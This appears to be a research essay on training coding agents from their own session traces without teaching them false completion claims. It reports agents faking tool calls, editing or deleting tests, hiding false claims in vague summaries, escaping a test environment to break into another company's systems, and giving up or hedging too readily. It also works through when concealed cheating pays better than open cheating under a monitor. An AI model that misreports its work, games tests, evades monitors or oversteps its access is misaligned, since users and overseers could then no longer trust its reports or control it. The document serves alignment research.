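Checking reports against traces assumes that the traces are accurate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation that found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A company that checks reports this way needs logs like those, which the agent cannot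 write to.

### Checking the result, now or later

Inspecting the final state avoids this dependence on the trace, but the inspection has to cover the state that the agent's claim describes. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for the previous version, because the new build had not yet started.

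Automatic tests also need protection from the agent. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that agents edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before the developers added defences. The system now withholds the tests until grading and reverses any edits to test files. In the opening example, reversing the edits would restore the deleted test, but it would also undo the nineteen conversions, because the task was to change the tests. The paper also reports that in 2.5% of cases the grader itself applied the reference solution, so the result no longer depended on what the agent had done.

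Even a well-protected test may check the wrong thing. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that passing tests is a faithful reward only if it means the agent did what the user intended. In tasks taken from real projects, part of that intention may lie in offline discussions or unwritten conventions. The developers therefore use a judge to find tasks whose instructions are unclear or whose tests don't match the instructions. Deployed sessions are even harder to check, because most users don't supply hidden tests with their requests, so someone would have to write them.

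A company can also wait to see what happens to the work before training on a session. If a colleague reverts a change the next day, or the project's automated tests fail on another machine, the company has evidence that it lacked when the session ended. But the newest sessions can't be used during the wait, which would not suit a cycle as short as Cursor's five hours. Later outcomes are also noisy. People revert working code because plans change, or keep broken code because nobody runs it. The deleted test might cause no trouble until the bug it would have caught appears.

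### Choosing which traces to keep

Better checks remove false successes, but they don't supply examples of honestly reported failure. The company has to deliberately keep some failed runs, after checking that their reports are honest. The earlier arithmetic on dilution suggests that even a modest number could hold q down. These runs may also contain poor work, which a developer can avoid teaching by training only on the closing message. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets developers give each assistant message a weight of 1 or 0.

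Some developers already train models on failed runs, for reasons unrelated to false claims. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving partial credit to runs that pass only some of the tests, because a reward of zero teaches the model little. This credit depends on the test results, not on what the agent reports, so an agent that passes seven tests out of ten gets the same credit whether it admits the three failures or claims that everything passed.

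The company could go further and reject every trace with a false report, even if the work is useful. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they sampled, so this rule could discard more than a third of the sessions. If false reports are more common on long tasks, the remaining data would also contain a larger share of short tasks. A narrower rule would discard fewer sessions by rejecting only false claims that the work is complete or tested, and allowing minor errors such as a wrong file count.

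### Correcting or leaving out the closing message

Rewriting a report to correct a false claim preserves the useful work in the session. In one case, an agent had tested a plugin only with a stand-in for the real program. Yang and colleagues suggest a report that gives the result of that test and adds that startup in the real program "remains to be checked". In another case, an agent claimed to have updated seven places in a program but had missed one. They recommend keeping the claims about the places it did update and flagging the one it missed, because withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress.

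Rewriting also lowers q in two ways, because each corrected report removes a false success and adds an honest failure. The filter in the worked example kept 120 false successes and 20 honest failures. If a detector found 87% of the false reports and an editor corrected them, about 16 false successes and 124 honest failures would remain, and q in the data would fall from 86% to 11%.

A correction can go wrong if it uses evidence the agent never had. Suppose a user discovers a fault a week later and the editor adds it to the report. Nothing in the agent's context pointed to that fault, so the successor learns to admit such faults now and then but can't learn when to do so. Kang and colleagues saw the same problem when they attached "I don't know" to random questions. A corrected message may also clash with the reasoning before it if that reasoning ends with a plan to report success.

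Giving every closing message a weight of zero is simpler, because nobody has to work out which ones are false. The successor then gets no direct practice at writing either false or honest reports, so at best it keeps the reporting habits it started with. This fits the result of Sandha and colleagues, whose model imitated only actions and kept about the same q. The successor would still train on the rest of the trace, so it would still learn to delete the failing test, and it could pick up false claims from progress updates in the middle of the session.

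### Penalising false claims

Discarding a bad trace does not train the model to avoid the behavior in it. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) measured how much this matters for a different fault, breaking a written policy. The agent, Qwen3-8B, did banking, travel and office tasks while attackers planted instructions in the material it read. A program checked every tool call against the policy.

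| Training | Runs that broke the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Imitating successful runs | 30.8% |
| Imitating successful runs that followed the policy | 28.8% |
| The same, then penalising failures that broke no rule | 31.9% |
| The same, then penalising failures of any kind | 20.2% |
| The same, then penalising runs that broke the policy | 10.3% |

Adding the policy check to the filter barely helped, but using the same check to choose negative examples cut violations by almost two-thirds. Penalising failures that didn't break the policy brought no improvement. Penalising failures of any kind helped somewhat, because 55% of them broke the policy. The benefit therefore seems to come from negative examples that contain a policy violation. Ending each of these examples at the forbidden call also seemed to help, though that difference could be due to chance.

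For completion claims, this suggests pairing two closing messages for the same trace, one false and one corrected, and training the model to prefer the corrected one. The result may not fully carry over, because a program can recognise a forbidden tool call more reliably than a false sentence.

Penalties can also teach a model to hide the fault. Hochberg analyses this with a model of an agent that can cheat openly or at some extra cost conceal it. Let d_O and d_K be the probabilities that a monitor detects open and concealed cheating, k the cost of cheating and c the extra cost of concealment. If undetected cheating earns 1 and detected cheating earns nothing, the expected payoffs are

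open: 1 − d_O − k

concealed: 1 − d_K − c − k.

Concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than open cheating whenever d_O − d_K > c, where d_O and d_K are the fractions of open and concealed cheating that the monitor catches, and c is the amount that concealment subtracts from the reward. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Undetected cheating earns 1, detected cheating earns 0, and cheating and concealing it each subtract 0.05. The expected reward is then 0.05 for open cheating and 0.6 for concealed cheating. Giving up on an impossible task earns 0, so the penalty stops the cheating only if the monitor catches more than 90% of concealed cheating.

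An agent might openly claim that "all tests pass" when it never ran them, or it might conceal the false claim in a careful summary that leaves the reader with the same impression. Williams and colleagues saw this kind of shift from open to concealed deception when a judge removed lies about bookings and the agent began steering users away from booking.

Hochberg reports that, because of this risk, OpenAI does not change the training rewards of runs flagged by its misalignment monitors. In the model, it is safer to ensure that cheating earns nothing whether or not a monitor notices it, for example by repairing the test that accepts unfinished work. Hiding the cheating then takes effort and earns no reward, but developers can repair only the flaws they know about.

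### Rewarding admissions

After o3, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Some coding tasks lacked network access or were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed an image that the question was about.

The rate of deception on coding tasks was 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5. When browsing tools were broken, the rates were 61% and 11%. GPT-5 also did better on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding test. These tests closely resemble the training, and GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways. On a separate benchmark of unanswerable questions, the rate at which the model correctly held back rose only from 44% to 53%. Apollo Research found one test on which GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, compared with 0% for o3. When the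 instructions strongly emphasized a goal, the rates were 21% and 1%.

#### Confessions

A second method is to train the model to report honestly on its answer in a separate output. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. In it, the model lists what the answer should have achieved, assesses whether it did, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

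*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not cheat on the confession too. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, trying to fool the grader has the higher expected reward. But once it has cheated, it can easily point to the evidence, so an honest confession may convince the judge nearly every time, while a denial works only half the time. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both answers and confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

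In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so it isn't comparable with q. If the model had misbehaved in half the cases, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour. Most of the missing confessions came from real confusion, which is also a common source of false completion claims. The argument is weaker for subtle faults, because a judge can verify "I deleted a test" much more easily than "nothing is wrong".

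Confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and the user still receives the original message. Using confessions to filter training data would undo the separation that makes them work. If a company drops every trace with a confession, the bad traces that remain are the ones the agent did not confess to, and the next model learns from those.

A small set of simple examples may be enough to train a model to admit what it did wrong. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which the model answered a factual question and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models secret goals in long agent tasks and told them not to reveal those goals. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the fine-tuned one almost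 always admitted it. However, the fine-tuned model was responding to questions, whereas an agent's closing message has to report failures without being asked.

### What the GPT-5.6 results show about this training

The GPT-5.6 models came out almost a year after OpenAI described its training on impossible tasks, and they gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Smyth and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that a narrow correction will solve the problem, because pressure to appear finished exists throughout the later stages of training.

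The result suggests that the problem wasn't solved, but it doesn't show that the training failed. OverclaimBench has no results for o3 or GPT-5, so nobody knows how GPT-5.6 would compare with a model that never had such training. Smyth and colleagues also show only that GPT-5.6 came later, not that OpenAI used the same method on it. Even if OpenAI did, other training may have weakened the effect.

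Another important difference between the tasks is that OpenAI rewarded admissions when something blocked the work, such as a tool error. An agent in OverclaimBench could read all 240 proofs but stops early, so no error message prompts it to admit anything.

The kinds of misleading report offer a further clue.

| Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
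| Three GPT-5.6 models (219 runs) | 48% | 45% | 6% |
| Nine other models (555 runs) | 55% | 21% | 25% |

The GPT-5.6 models made explicit false claims slightly less often than the other models. Their high total comes from omissions. Training that discourages false statements could produce this pattern, but so could many other differences between the companies' models, and five file-review tasks are too few to show which explanation is right.

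OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also provides some evidence from tasks closer to the original training. It describes tests with unreliable tools and impossible coding tasks. In cases that a monitor of the model's reasoning had missed, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that its tools were unavailable and often planned to disclose this, but its final response might still present unverified work as complete. So the problem persists to some extent even when an obstacle is obvious.

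Developers could directly test whether honesty learned on impossible tasks carries over to long, tedious ones. They would train two copies of a model, only one of them on impossible tasks, and then give both copies a mixture of the two kinds of task. If the copy trained on impossible tasks was more honest only on those tasks, developers would also need to reward accurate accounts of partial work.

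### Agents that give up too easily

An agent can avoid false claims by hedging everything or not attempting the work. Suppose a true claim of success scores 1, an admission of failure scores 0 and a false claim scores −λ. Claiming success then has a higher expected score than admitting failure only if the agent's chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9, so under the larger penalty the agent would report failure on work that was 85% likely to be correct.

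Yu's agent may have become too cautious in this way. After it learned from negative examples, its success rate fell from 64.3% to zero on travel tasks that required it to change something, such as making a booking. But the test set included only six travel tasks, and the agent improved on similar office tasks. OpenAI has noticed a milder form of this caution, in which models make unnecessary requests for confirmation. It tracks these requests alongside deceptive behaviours in its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and describes them in its GPT-5.6 card as a way of avoiding a task.

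Rewarding admissions creates the same risk. Hochberg adds a reward for reporting that a task is impossible, and the developer checks some of these reports and withholds the reward from those found to be false. Suppose this reward is 0.7, honest work on a solvable task is worth 0.8 (a reward of 1 minus 0.2 for the work involved), and concealed cheating is still worth 0.6. The agent's best choice depends on the probability it assigns to the task being impossible.

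| Share of reports checked | Works honestly | Conceals a false claim | Reports the task as impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 12.5% | Never | Above 12.5% |
| 19% | Below 25% | Never | Above 25% |
| 50% | Below 25% | 25% to 71% | Above 71% |

Without checks, the agent abandons tasks that it has good reason to think it can finish. Checking half of its reports that a task is impossible deters this, but it also gives honest reports on doubtful tasks a lower expected reward than false claims of success. Better detection of cheating helps with both problems. If the monitor caught 60% of concealed cheating instead of 30%, and half of the reports were still checked, the agent would work honestly when the chance that the task is impossible is at most 39% and report it as impossible above that, without ever cheating.

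Yang and colleagues propose a way to test whether a grader encourages hedging. The tester writes three reports on the same trace, one overstated, one accurate and one overcautious. The grader should give all three the same mark for the work, and give the accurate one the best mark for reporting.

### A test for amplification

To find out whether its filter raises q, a developer could train three copies of one base model, each on a different selection from the same pool of sessions.

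| Training traces | Failed runs in the data | Expected effect on q |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the agent reported as successful | Only false successes | Rises towards 100% |
| Sessions whose final state passed an independent check | None, if the check is accurate | Unclear |
| A random sample | Both kinds, in their original proportions | Little change |

Each selection should contain the same number of traces and a similar mix of tasks. The developer would then run all three models and the base model on the same fixed set of tasks, and independently check both the results and the reports. A higher q for the first model than for the third would count as amplification. The second model would show the effect of training on data with no failures.

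The number of runs needed depends on the size of the rise. To detect a change from q₁ to q₂ with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each model needs about

7.85 × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

failed runs. For a rise from 50% to 60% this gives 385, or some 960 runs in all if the models fail 40% of the time. A rise to 86%, as in the worked example, would show up in about 25 failed runs. A rise to 55% would take about 1,560.

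These figures apply only if runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. With four failed runs per task and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the developer needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many failed runs, or about 730. Adding tasks is therefore better than adding attempts, and Smyth and colleagues make a similar point about their five scenarios. Training results also vary by chance, so the developer should train each version several times with different random seeds.

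The three models may also fail at different tasks. If the second model becomes more capable, its remaining failures will be on harder tasks, where q might differ for reasons unrelated to the training data. Including some impossible tasks would solve this, because every model fails them. The developer should also count omissions and evasive reports, and record how often each model gives up on tasks that the base model can finish, because a model could otherwise lower its q by saying less or attempting less.
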